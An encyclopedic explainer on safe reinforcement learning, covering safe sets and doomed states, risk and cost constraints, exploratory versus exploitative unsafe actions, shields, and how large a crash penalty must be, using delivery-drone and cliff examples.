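# Unsafe exploitation in reinforcement learning, and runtime filtering of actions

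## Policies, rewards and unsafe actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that have scored well. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list games, robotics, data-centre cooling, healthcare and the fine-tuning of language models among the uses of reinforcement learning.

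Basic reinforcement learning does not forbid harmful actions. An agent may do damage while it tries things out, and also later, when it takes the action it rates best. Safe reinforcement learning addresses both problems. One of its tools is the runtime filter, which checks each action before it takes effect. Defining an unsafe action for this check needs care, because the harm often comes long after the action that made it unavoidable.

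### A drone among buildings

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an article in Communications of the ACM, uses a delivery drone as its running example. The drone flies over a grid of cells, with columns numbered from west to east and rows lettered from south to north. It has to deliver a package without hitting a building.

The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. In the simplest model, it is the cell the drone is in. An action is a move north, east, south or west. Wind makes the result uncertain. A drone in cell 4A that heads north arrives in 4B with probability p, but with probability 1 − p a southwest wind carries it into 5B, which is a building. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward is the number that the agent receives after each step. In one of the article's training runs,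 the drone gets a positive reward at its destination, a negative one for a collision and a small negative one for every step to discourage delay.

A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Most definitions also include a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action.

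Whoever builds the model has to make sure it meets that condition. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that two identical camera images can correspond to different velocities, so the image alone does not determine what a given action will do. A drone hovering ten metres from a wall and a drone flying at the same wall at full speed may occupy the same cell. A model that records only cells treats them as one state, although the second drone is about to crash.

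### Return, action value and greedy choice

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. It can name a single action or give odds, in which case π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. Training looks for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of the rewards from now on, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives numerical examples of discounting. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent 15 steps away from it and 0.84 to an agent 17 steps away. A lower γ shortens the agent's horizon. At ten steps a second, γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of about two seconds.

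The action value Q(s, a) is the return that the agent can expect on average if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. For the best possible policy these values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q\*(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in each. The value of a move is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best move from the drone's next position, averaged over the positions where the wind might put it. The agent rarely knows the transition probabilities, so it has to estimate Q from experience, and its estimates can be wrong.

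A greedy choice is the action with the highest estimated Q. Suppose the drone reaches a fork on a day without wind. A gap between two buildings leads to the door in 15 steps, and the route around them takes 17. If the only reward is a 1 at the door, the value is 0.86 for the gap and 0.84 for the longer route, so the greedy choice is the gap.

A drone that chose greedily from its first flight might never discover the gap, because it would keep to the first route that worked. The usual remedy is to mix in some random moves. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the best-known method, epsilon-greedy, and calls it simplistic. The agent exploits, meaning that it takes the best-rated action, with probability 1 − epsilon, and explores with probability epsilon. If epsilon is 0.1 and the drone explores by picking at random from all four directions, it takes the best-rated direction in 92.5% of steps,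 because a random pick sometimes lands on it. The safety literature uses the same letter, ε, for an unrelated quantity, the permitted risk of failure.

### Failure states, doomed states and the safe set

A failure state is one that the safety requirement forbids. Failure states are usually easy for the engineer to specify. For the drone, they are the cells with a building in them. An action can be unsafe even if it does not lead straight into a failure state. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) explains that an agent that avoids failure one step at a time may reach a state that is not itself a failure state but from which it can no longer avoid failing.

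A car is driving towards a cliff at 20 metres per second on a road too narrow to turn. Its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 40 metres to stop. The driver, who plays the role of the policy, chooses an action ten times a second. At 41 metres from the edge, the car can still stop. If it holds its speed for one more step, it is 39 metres from the edge and no later action can save it. Even with the brakes fully on from then, it goes over the edge about 3.4 seconds, or 34 steps, later. The unsafe action was holding speed at 41 metres, and every action after it may be the best available.

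The state at 39 metres is a doomed state: not yet a failure, but one from which no choice of actions can rule failure out. The states that are neither failed nor doomed form the safe set, from which the agent can avoid failure for ever. For a system without randomness, Massiani and colleagues define it as

{ s : some policy exists that, from s, never reaches a failure state }

and show that it is the largest set in which a system can be safe. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) has a toy version small enough to take in at a glance, a spaceship with five numbered states. State 5 is the crash. State 4 is doomed. States 1, 2 and 3 make up the safe set, because each of them offers at least one action that leads to another state in the set. An unsafe action is one that may take the agent out of that set, and an agent that starts inside and takes only safe actions never runs out of them.

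The longer an agent can be doomed before it fails, the further ahead a check must look to detect the doom. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) assumes that a doomed agent fails within some fixed number of steps. Under that assumption, a perfect planner that looks far enough ahead can avoid both doomed and failed states. In the car example, a check that looks ten steps ahead finds nothing wrong with holding speed at 41 metres.

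In cell 4A, the drone is next to buildings in 5A and 5B. The article on shields considers moves north and east from there, and the southwest wind can turn either into a collision with 5B. If safety must be guaranteed, 4A therefore counts as doomed, even though the drone would usually escape. Doomed here means that no available move guarantees escape, whereas the car in a doomed state was certain to fail. The doomed region also extends well beyond the cells that touch a building. The article marks cells from which the worst-case wind can force a crash in one, two and three steps.

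Terminology varies across the field. The safe set is called the winning region in work on shields, which treats the wind as an opponent in a game, and the viability kernel in control theory. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends the viability kernel to random environments by requiring that the agent can avoid failure with probability one. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) calls doomed states "irrecoverable" and gives the example of a fast car on a slippery surface. The most confusing term is "safe", which *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies to every state that is not a failure, including that of a robot that has stumbled past recovery but has not yet hit the ground.

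### How strict a safety requirement can be

The strictest requirement is never to fail:

P( s_t is not a failure state, for every t ) = 1

Under this rule, the agent has to stay in the safe set whatever the environment does. The rule treats a gust that comes every minute the same as one that comes once in a century, and the article on shields acknowledges that this may be overly conservative. A drone flying near erratic aircraft may have no action that satisfies the rule.

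A weaker requirement allows failure with probability at most ε within h steps:

P( s_t is a failure state for some t ≤ h ) ≤ ε

The horizon h is needed because small risks add up. A drone with a one-in-a-thousand chance of collision at every step has a 2% chance of colliding within 20 steps and a 99% chance within 5,000. With no time limit, the probability reaches one, and the requirement becomes almost as strict as never failing. The article suggests the length of the mission or the life of the battery as a natural choice of h.

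The article counts an action as safe if, after taking it, the agent can still keep the probability of reaching a failure state within h steps at or below ε.

Whether an action is unsafe depends on its risk when the agent takes it, not on how it turns out. Suppose the limit is 0.05. A move with a collision risk of 0.02 is safe even if a gust then throws the drone against a wall, while a move with a risk of 0.3 is unsafe even if the drone doesn't hit anything. The number of collisions is therefore a poor measure of how often an agent acted unsafely. It can be too high or too low, and over a small number of flights it can be badly misleading.

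Judging each action separately can let an agent exceed a limit on total risk. The article gives a small model in which the risk over four steps may not exceed 0.1, and a policy stays within this limit if it takes a certain risky action at most once. A rule that checks one action at a time permits the risky action at every step, because the agent could still act cautiously afterwards. An agent that takes the risky action every time therefore exceeds the limit. The alternative is to track the risks already taken, but this tends to be conservative and hard to compute.

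The third kind of requirement puts a budget on expected total cost. The designer assigns a cost c to undesirable states or actions, for instance 1 for every step inside a no-fly zone, and demands that the average total stay below a budget d:

E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

Wachi and colleagues count the formulation based on expected total cost among the most popular. They attribute its appeal to the fact that expected total cost has the same form as the expected return, which makes it convenient for training methods that trade one off against the other.

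Because the budget is an average, it does not limit any single flight. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how much episodes can vary under such a budget. In its small decision process, an agent can stop or repeat an action that brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage. Under a hard limit of five units, the best policy takes exactly five every time. If the limit is instead an expected budget of c units, the best policy chooses at random at each step, continuing with probability c/(1 + c). With a budget of five, the average damage is five units, but one episode in six has no damage and about one in three has more than five units.

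The probability of entering a failure state at least once can never exceed the expected number of steps spent in failure states, so an undiscounted budget of ε on that number also enforces a risk limit of ε. Discounting weakens this guarantee because later violations count for less. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) calculate by how much, and they use constraints of this kind to train a small drone to fly between waypoints without collisions. With γ = 0.99, a horizon of 20 steps and a limit of 0.05, their bound allows the true risk to exceed the limit by about 0.006.

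A limit on the probability of a violation does not guarantee an equal limit on the expected time in violation. A drone with a 1% chance of drifting into a no-fly zone, and of then needing 20 steps to get out, satisfies a risk limit of 0.05. Its expected time in the zone is 0.2 steps, four times a budget of 0.05. Conversely, a large budget for expected time may not limit the probability of a violation. If the drone may spend an average of one step per flight in the zone, it can clip a corner on every flight, which makes its probability of a violation 1. The expected undiscounted count equals the probability only when failure ends the flight, as a crash does, because a drone can then fail at most once.

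The safety requirement determines which routes the drone can take. The article on shields describes an experiment in which wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone at each step, and the risk limit over 20 steps was 0.00, 0.03 or 0.05. With a limit of 0.03 or 0.05, the drone could still fly between the buildings, but slightly farther from the walls. With a limit of 0.00, it had to fly around the buildings.

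Whether a single move is safe also depends on the requirement. Suppose the drone heads north from cell 4A, with a 5% chance that a gust diverts it into a crash. The move violates the requirement never to fail. Looking one step ahead, it also exceeds a risk limit of 0.03 but just meets a limit of 0.05. It uses half of a budget of 0.1 expected crashes per flight, and whether the whole flight stays within that budget depends on the drone's later moves.

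## Unsafe exploration and unsafe exploitation

An exploratory unsafe action is one that the agent takes because it is exploring, for instance because a random draw picked it. An exploitative unsafe action is one that the agent takes because its policy rates that action best. Both kinds may lead to crashes that look the same, but only exploitative unsafe actions remain when exploration stops.

This difference gives a way to count exploitative violations. They are the violations that remain after freezing the policy, so that it no longer learns, and setting exploration to zero, so that the agent always takes its best-rated action.

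The test estimates the risk of a policy. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) defines this as the probability that an agent following the policy enters an error state, the paper's term for a failure state. During training, the agent mixes best-rated moves with random ones, and this mixture has its own risk. The test removes the random moves and estimates the risk of always choosing the best-rated move.

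Detecting rare failures takes many test runs. A policy that crashes in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of completing 20 runs without a crash. That chance drops below 5% only at 59 runs.

An agent's returns can't replace a count of its failures. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces a grid from Geibel and Wysotzki's paper in which the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. Entering an error state ends the episode without a penalty. The returns of a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible vary no more than those of a policy that heads for the goals, so steady returns don't show that a policy is safe.

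### A cliff edge and a choice of routes

An agent is walking along the edge of a cliff on a day without wind. Every move goes exactly where the agent aims it, and one of the four directions leads over the edge. The policy rates walking on along the edge best. With epsilon at 0.1, the agent picks a random direction in one decision out of ten, and a quarter of those picks lead over the edge. Its chance of stepping off is therefore 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 per decision. Over ten decisions on the edge, the chance of a fall is

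1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.22

With epsilon at 0, the agent never steps off. All its falls were exploratory.

How often the agent falls during training also depends on the learning method. In a common version of this example, the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for a fall. Q-learning estimates the value of each action as if the agent will act greedily from then on. A greedy agent never falls, so Q-learning settles on the short path along the edge, and the agent keeps falling because it still makes random moves. Sarsa estimates values for the policy the agent follows, including the random moves, so it learns a longer path away from the edge. If epsilon shrinks gradually to zero, both methods end up with the path along the edge, which is safe once the agent stops making random moves.

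The second example has no such happy ending. A delivery drone can take a short route of 6 steps, with a 5% risk of a crash, or a safe route of 14 steps. Reaching the goal pays 100, each step costs 1 and a crash costs 50. Assume that there is no discounting and that a crash, if it happens, comes on the last step. The expected returns are

short route: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 50 − 6 = 86.5

safe route: 100 − 14 = 86

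The short route is worth half a point more, so the optimal agent always takes it and crashes in one run out of twenty, even with epsilon at 0. Its estimates are exactly right, so more training would not change its choice, but a large enough penalty for crashing would.

The test needs a stated risk limit before anyone can count violations, because a 5% risk exceeds a 3% limit but not a 5% limit.

Exploration can even make this drone a little safer. Suppose it explores only at the fork, where it picks one of the two routes at random with probability 0.1. It then takes the safe route in 5% of runs, and its crash rate is 4.75%, compared with 5% without exploration. An engineer comparing the two rates might conclude that exploration was harmless and overlook the remaining crashes.

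### From safe exploration to safety throughout

Much of the early work on safety in reinforcement learning was about exploration. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2012) address the problem that trial and error can damage the learning system or its surroundings. They warn that epsilon-greedy exploration may constantly crash a hovering helicopter, especially if random moves are frequent. Their method starts with a safe but not very good controller and adds small random disturbances to its actions. Larger disturbances uncover more improvements but raise the risk of damage.

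García and Fernández also observe that maximising the expected return does not necessarily prevent rare, large losses, for example in investment portfolios. The two-route drone has the same problem. However, they present it as a reason to explore more carefully, not as a separate danger that would remain after exploration ends.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, criticise the assumption behind most exploration algorithms that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can eventually undo every mistake. Most physical systems would break long before the agent had explored them properly, and a crashed helicopter, for example, cannot fly back to its starting point. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require that, if the agent is recalled at a random moment, some return policy will bring it back to its starting state with at least a set probability,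 which they call the safety level. Deciding whether any policy meets this requirement is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that it can check efficiently, though this may rule out some safe ways of exploring.

The requirement applies to the whole outward journey, including moves the agent makes for reward, so it also covers exploitation, although the paper's subject is exploration. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) also focuses on exploration. It describes unsafe decisions during exploration as a fault of most learning algorithms and proposes that a rover on an unknown map should work outwards from places already known to be safe.

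The 2015 survey by García and Fernández defines safe reinforcement learning more broadly, as learning in problems where safety matters during "learning and/or deployment". It sorts the methods into two families. The first changes what the agent maximises, for instance by making it maximise its worst possible return. Most of these methods are designed to produce a safe policy by the end of training, not to make exploration safe along the way. The second changes how the agent explores without changing its goal, and most of these methods are designed to keep the agent out of danger while it learns. The families correspond roughly to exploitative and exploratory unsafe actions, although the survey does not use those terms.

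One of the survey's examples, taken from work by Heger in 1994, shows how small a gain in expected return can outweigh a bad possible outcome. Leaving aside an identical amount that both policies receive for later steps, one has an expected return of 311 but can return as little as 44, while the other always returns 310. An agent that maximises expected return chooses the first policy because it returns one more point on average.

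*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines safe reinforcement learning as learning an optimal policy while satisfying a safety specification during both the learning and execution phases, rather than the earlier "and/or". An agent that crashes in only one of the phases still does not meet this definition. The paper's method is the shield, a runtime filter computed from the specification and a model of the environment.

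Later work on shields did not always give the two phases equal weight. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) describes the danger mainly as one of exploration. In 2025 Könighofer, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, published *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* with several of the same co-authors. It says that an agent may choose unsafe actions "even during exploitation", directly after mentioning penalties for such actions, so it does not treat penalties as a guarantee either.

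This claim is about what training guarantees, so one counterexample is enough to establish it, and the two-route drone is one. The example doesn't show how often trained agents take unsafe actions, which depends on the task, the reward and the quality of the agent's estimates.

### Borderline cases

The distinction between unsafe exploration and unsafe exploitation is clear for an agent with a finished policy and an exploration rate, epsilon, that engineers can set to zero, but it is less clear for many other agents.

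Some training methods deliberately keep the agent's choices random by adding a small entropy bonus to its reward. If the bonus has weight α, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q includes the future bonuses. With α = 10, an action whose Q is 50 lower than the best action's is still about 0.7% as likely to be chosen. An agent on a cliff edge will therefore occasionally step off, and the policy has no separate exploration rate (epsilon) that could be set to zero to prevent this.

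Engineers can test such a policy in two ways. The first is to make the agent always take its most probable action. If the falls stop, they were exploratory. A second test should run the policy exactly as it will operate, because the falls will continue after deployment if the agent still picks its actions at random. Sometimes the randomness has a purpose other than learning. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can beat any fixed choice, so a good policy has to be random, and forcing it to take its most probable action would test a different policy. Violations by a policy like this count as exploitative, because the agent rates the random mixture itself as best.

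Suppose engineers freeze a drone's policy halfway through training, and the drone flies into the same building on every run. The crashes are exploitative because the drone is taking the action its policy wrongly rates best, rather than trying something out. More training might fix the fault, but the crashes still count as exploitative because the term describes how the agent chose the action.

The test also has to freeze the policy, as well as set epsilon to zero, because further updates can change which actions a half-trained policy chooses. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, studied agents that learn to play Atari video games with a neural network that estimates Q. In a typical run, a single update of the network changed the best-rated action in about 10% of all states. The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change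 of that size would take, and the median answer was 1,000. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes the underlying problem, which is that each update uses a small batch of examples but also shifts the network's outputs for states outside the batch.

These changes act as a form of exploration. Schaul and colleagues set epsilon to zero after the first 2% of training, and in many games the agent still learned well. When they also had the agent act on a copy of the network that was updated only every 120,000 frames, which kept its choices fixed for long stretches, performance collapsed in most games. An agent that keeps learning at epsilon 0 is therefore still exploring, and a count of its violations would mix exploratory and exploitative ones.

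Churn also limits how well a test result applies to later versions of a policy. In the game Pong, each update still changed the best-rated action in about 5% of states late in training, when the score had stopped improving. Two versions of a policy one update apart can therefore have the same score but act differently in those states. Schaul and colleagues found less churn where the gap in value between the best action and the runner-up was larger, so an update is probably more likely to switch the drone between routes worth 86.5 and 86 than to send a walker over a cliff. Even so, a safety test is evidence only for the version of the policy that was tested.

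A neural network gives a value to every action, even in states unlike any in its training, so the agent can have a highest-rated action with no experience to support the rating. If that action is unsafe, taking it is exploitative under the definition used here, because the agent did not choose it in order to learn, even if it learns something from the result. Setting epsilon to zero would not prevent the action, except when the agent breaks an exact tie at random, so the test needs a fixed rule for ties to give a repeatable result.

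In their 2012 paper, García and Fernández treat unfamiliar states as dangerous. Their agent stores the states it has experienced and counts a new state as known if it lies within a set distance of the nearest stored one. An unknown state has a risk of 1 by definition, and the original safe controller takes over there. This is cautious, since many unknown states are harmless. The method also assumes that no known state is an error state. Unlike lowering epsilon, however, it does guard against greedy actions in unknown states.

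A random action can cause a crash even if every later action is greedy. The car from the previous section needs 40 metres to stop. At 41 metres from the cliff, the policy rates braking best, but a random draw makes the car hold its speed. It then brakes as hard as it can for 34 steps and goes over the edge. If a log recorded only the last action before the fall, the crash would appear to come from a greedy decision to brake. But the random action took the car out of the safe set, so the crash is exploratory. The test confirms this if the car starts at a distance from which it can still stop. If the test started at 39 metres, even a perfect policy would fail it.

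The reverse order, in which a safe random move leads to an unsafe greedy action, is harder to classify. Suppose that the policy keeps an agent two cells from a cliff, and a random move puts it on the edge. That move was safe, because the agent can stand on the edge without falling. But the agent has seldom been there, so its estimates are poor, and it rates stepping off as the best action. A test with epsilon at 0 and the usual starting point records no falls, because the agent never reaches the edge. Stepping off is still a greedy action, though, and a gust of wind could put the agent on the edge as easily as a random move could. To find such actions, engineers have to start the frozen policy from a wide range of safe states, including those that the agent reached only by exploring.

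Sometimes no single action is to blame for exceeding a risk limit. Suppose a flight may carry a risk of at most 10%. A random detour with a 6% risk followed by a greedy shortcut with a 5% risk brings the total to 10.7%. The flight stays within the limit without exploration, so under the test the excess is due to exploration, even though the greedy shortcut contributed nearly half of the risk. Moldovan and Abbeel give a related example in which the same first action begins both a policy that is safe at a level of 0.8 and one that is certain to end in a state with no way out. They conclude that safety is a property of policies, not of single states or actions. When a requirement adds up risk over time, the test can establish the risk of the frozen policy, but it cannot always divide the blame for one flight among its moves.

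### Ending exploration and training in simulation

One common precaution is to reduce epsilon during training and set it to zero before deployment. This fully protects the agent on the cliff edge but doesn't help the drone with two routes, which will crash about 50 times in 1,000 deliveries as long as it follows its optimal policy. If an agent keeps learning after deployment, even the exploratory actions may return, because the updates keep changing which actions it rates best.

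Training in simulation makes crashes during exploration harmless. This matters because some exploration methods would destroy a physical helicopter many times over before it learned to hover. But engineers then transfer the finished policy to the real machine, and its exploitative unsafe actions come with it. A drone trained in a perfect simulator would still learn to take the short route, and an imperfect simulator can also introduce wrong estimates.

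The number of crashes during training is therefore a poor guide to safety after deployment. The agent on the cliff edge may fall hundreds of times in training and never again, while the drone crashes at almost the same rate during training and afterward. Recording which actions were chosen at random helps to explain individual accidents, but engineers have to test the frozen policy to find out which accidents will continue once exploration stops. If the policy fails that test, they have to change it or block its unsafe actions, because there is no exploration left to reduce.

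## When the best-rewarded policy is itself unsafe

More training can correct an agent's wrong estimates, but a policy can be unsafe even when every estimate is right. If an agent knows the exact value of every action, always takes the best one, and still acts unsafely, the cause is the objective its designers set, meaning the reward, the discount factor and any limit on cost.

### Harm that the reward leaves out

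An agent has no reason to avoid a harm that doesn't affect its reward. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) documents an example in a set of simulated robot tasks. One task rewards the agent for circling a point at a set radius. Crossing the arena's boundary doesn't reduce the reward but is counted separately as a cost. The researchers trained an agent with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard learning method that ignores such costs. At the hardest level, the agent circled at the rewarded radius, outside the boundary, for an entire recorded episode.

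The hardest level has a tighter boundary than the easiest one and two extra obstacles. The agent's average return was nearly the same at both levels, 127.5 and 127.0, but its average cost was 99.4 at the hardest level and 45.0 at the easiest.

Even a small gain in reward is enough to make an agent accept a harm that the reward doesn't penalize. In another of the tasks, the agent has to reach as many goals as it can in an arena with hazards. In one recorded episode, the PPO agent went straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while an agent trained under a cost limit went around most of them and reached 31. Their average returns were also close, at 36.6 for the PPO agent and 33.2 for the cost-limited one.

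The researchers left the costs out on purpose, as a baseline for the safer agents. Unintended flaws in rewards are also common. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight simple sanity checks and found flaws in nearly all the reward functions they tested from published self-driving research. The checks cover reward design in general, so the result does not show how often a reward omits a harm altogether.

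### A penalty below the threshold

Designers can add the missing harm to the reward as a penalty, but a small penalty may not change the best policy. Take the two-route delivery drone, with its 5% risk of a crash on the short route. If a crash costs c instead of 50, the expected returns are

short route: 0.95 × 100 − 6 − 0.05c = 89 − 0.05c

safe route: 100 − 14 = 86

The short route is better when c is below 60, and the routes tie at 60. The drone always takes the safe route when c is above 60, so the original penalty of 50 was too small by just over 10.

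The threshold depends on quantities that a designer may not connect with safety. The short route saves 8 steps but carries a probability r of losing the delivery reward of 100 and incurring the penalty c. The safe route earns more on average if r × (100 + c) is more than 8, so the threshold for c is 8/r − 100. At a crash risk of 1% it is 700, and at 0.1% it is 7,900. If the drone must never crash, the penalty therefore has to be larger when crashes are rarer, and the probability of a rare crash is also harder to estimate.

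A penalty that was large enough can also become too small when other parts of the reward change. Suppose the penalty is 100, and the designer doubles the amount subtracted from the reward for each step to speed up deliveries. The threshold rises from 60 to 220, and the drone goes back to the short route.

### Harm that comes late

Discounting shrinks a penalty that lies far in the future. Suppose a drone can pick up an extra parcel worth 5, but the detour leaves it with too little battery to reach any landing site. It will crash 60 steps later, whatever it does. The penalty for a crash is 100 and the discount factor is 0.95, so at the moment of choice the penalty weighs

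100 × 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6

Ignoring all other rewards, the drone picks up the parcel because 5 is more than 4.6. Its action values correctly account for the crash and when it happens, but taking the parcel is still the best choice under this objective.

The penalty would have to exceed 109 to prevent this. If the battery lasted 120 steps, it would have to exceed about 2,360. With a discount factor of 0.99, the original penalty would be discounted to about 55, and the drone would leave the parcel behind.

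### A risk budget that gets spent

Designers can limit the average number of crashes instead of penalising them. Suppose the two-route drone may have at most 0.02 expected crashes per run. Without a penalty, the short route is worth 89 and the safe route 86. A drone that takes the short route with probability q has 0.05q expected crashes per run, so it can raise q to 0.4 before reaching the limit.

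The best policy takes the risky route 40% of the time. It earns an average return of 87.2 and crashes in one run out of 50. Always taking the safe route would also satisfy the budget, but would return only 86.

This is acceptable if the designer considers faster deliveries worth one crash in 50 runs. But if the designer meant the budget as a margin for error, the agent's plan now includes accidents that the designer only meant to tolerate.

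### Raising the penalty far enough

One could object that a large enough penalty would have stopped both the drone on the short route and the drone with the low battery. A theorem by Massiani and colleagues supports this when the requirement is never to fail. They assume that actions have no random effects, that rewards are bounded, and that an agent that can no longer avoid failure will fail within T steps. If the agent starts in the safe set, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy avoids failure for ever and collects the highest return that any safe policy can achieve.

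The proof compares the value of doomed states with that of safe ones. A doomed agent has to pay the penalty p within T steps, and discounting reduces its weight to no less than γᵀp. If R is the largest reward for a step in a doomed state, the value of such a state is at most

R × (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) − γᵀp

This bound falls without limit as p grows. From a safe state, however, at least one policy never fails and so never incurs the penalty, which gives the state's value a lower bound that does not depend on p. Once p is large enough, no immediate reward can make leaving the safe set worthwhile.

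Larger penalties also work, because an optimal agent never incurs a penalty that exceeds the threshold. Its return is the same whether the penalty is twice the threshold or a thousand times the threshold, so in this setting an excessive penalty does not make the optimal policy overly cautious.

Massiani and colleagues give a formula for a sufficient penalty:

p\* = [ R × (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min ] / γᵀ

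R_out is the largest reward for an action that leads to a state outside the safe set, and R_in is the smallest reward for one that leads to a state inside it. V_min is the lowest value of any safe state under the best safe policy. For the drone with the low battery, R_out is 5, and R, R_in and V_min are all 0. T is 59, because the drone is doomed one step after it decides to take the parcel. The formula gives 5/0.95⁶⁰, or about 109, which matches the direct calculation. If the doomed drone also received a reward of 1 per step until it crashed, for instance for staying in the air, the threshold would be about 502.

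Designers can rarely calculate this threshold in a real problem, because they would first have to solve much of the control problem. They would need to know where the safe set ends, how long an agent can delay a failure it can no longer avoid, and how well the best safe policy does from its worst starting point.

The delay before failure matters most, because the required penalty grows exponentially with the ratio of that delay to the agent's time horizon. In one of the paper's examples, a robot on a shelf loses reward until it reaches the far end but gains reward while falling off. With a horizon of one unit of time and the dimensions used in the paper's plots, the required penalty is about 4.4 if the fall takes one unit and about 295 if it takes five. A longer horizon does not always reduce the required penalty, because it also gives more weight to the rewards that the robot loses by staying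 on the shelf.

The threshold also depends on how the designer rewards the task. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that had to reach a stable position without crashing or drifting out of radio range. When they gave it a reward of 1 per step for being near the target position at any speed, the threshold penalty was 111, because the satellite could earn rewards in states from which it could not recover. When they subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use, the threshold was 136. When they rewarded it only for being at rest at the target, any positive penalty was enough.

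Another recommendation is to penalise the earlier of two doomed states if one leads to the other. For the drone, this means applying the penalty when it passes the last point from which it can land, rather than when it crashes. This removes most of the delay before the penalty, but the designer has to know where that point is.

Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty, though harmless in theory, can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems in training, so the smallest sufficient penalty is probably preferable. Tomilin and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of choosing a penalty with experiments in CRAX, where they varied the violation penalty in a method that also shows the agent how much of its cost budget remains. In the task of reaching goals among hazards, the cost limit was 25. Raising the penalty from 1 to 5 reduced the return from 34.6 to 20.1 but barely changed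 the cost, which went from 93.6 to 92.8. A penalty of 20 brought the cost down to 12.2, but the return fell to −11.2.

These results, each averaged over three training runs, do not contradict the theorem, because the agents were not optimal. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough for policies represented by neural networks. Their proof treats the values of safe and doomed states as independent, but changing a network's output for one state can also change its output for others. The theorem also assumes correct values for failures the agent never saw in training.

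### Policies that remain random

An entropy bonus, which rewards random choices, keeps the probability of every action above zero, including unsafe ones, so no finite penalty can make the policy perfectly safe. *Viability of Future Actions* extends the theorem to this case, again for actions without random effects. For any δ above zero, any large enough finite penalty keeps the probability of each unsafe action in a safe state at or below δ. A large enough penalty also brings the policy as close as desired to the best policy that takes only safe actions.

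Engineers often deploy a version of the policy that always takes the most probable action. This version is exactly safe if the penalty is above a finite threshold.

For the random policy, δ limits the probability of one action at one decision, so the risk still adds up over a run.

The penalty also has to grow with the weight α of the entropy bonus. Because each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q/α), an unsafe action has a probability of at most 0.001 if its value is 6.9α below the best action's. This gap is 69 when α = 10 and 138 when α = 20. In the paper's experiments on a small grid with a cliff, any fixed penalty became too small once α was high enough.

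With a large enough penalty, however, the bonus can make the most probable actions more cautious. An agent at the edge of a cliff has fewer safe actions to choose from, so it can earn less of the bonus there and tends to stay away. The researchers tested this with a pendulum that earned more reward the closer it was to 40 degrees, where its motor was too weak to hold it. Tipping past 90 degrees incurred a penalty of 90. Under the trained policies, the pendulum leaned towards the target but stopped short of the angle from which it could not recover. With a higher α, it stayed more upright and withstood stronger random disturbances to its actions.

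A simulated hopping robot also coped with more disturbance when α was higher, but it moved more slowly. In some cases it learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright.

### When every route carries some risk

Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to random environments where the agent can avoid failure whatever happens. The two-route drone can do this because its longer route has no risk, so any penalty above 60 keeps it safe.

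Now suppose the longer route has a 1% risk of a crash, while the short one still has 5%. The drone can also stay on the ground, which pays nothing. The expected returns become

short route: 89 − 0.05c

longer route: 0.99 × 100 − 14 − 0.01c = 85 − 0.01c

staying on the ground: 0

The drone takes the short route for penalties below 100, takes the longer one for penalties between 100 and 8,500, and never takes off for penalties above 8,500. Staying on the ground is right if the drone must never crash. But a designer who would accept a 3% risk of crashing wants the packages delivered, so a very large penalty is as unsuitable as a very small one. Massiani and colleagues likewise expect penalties to harm performance when no policy can rule out failure.

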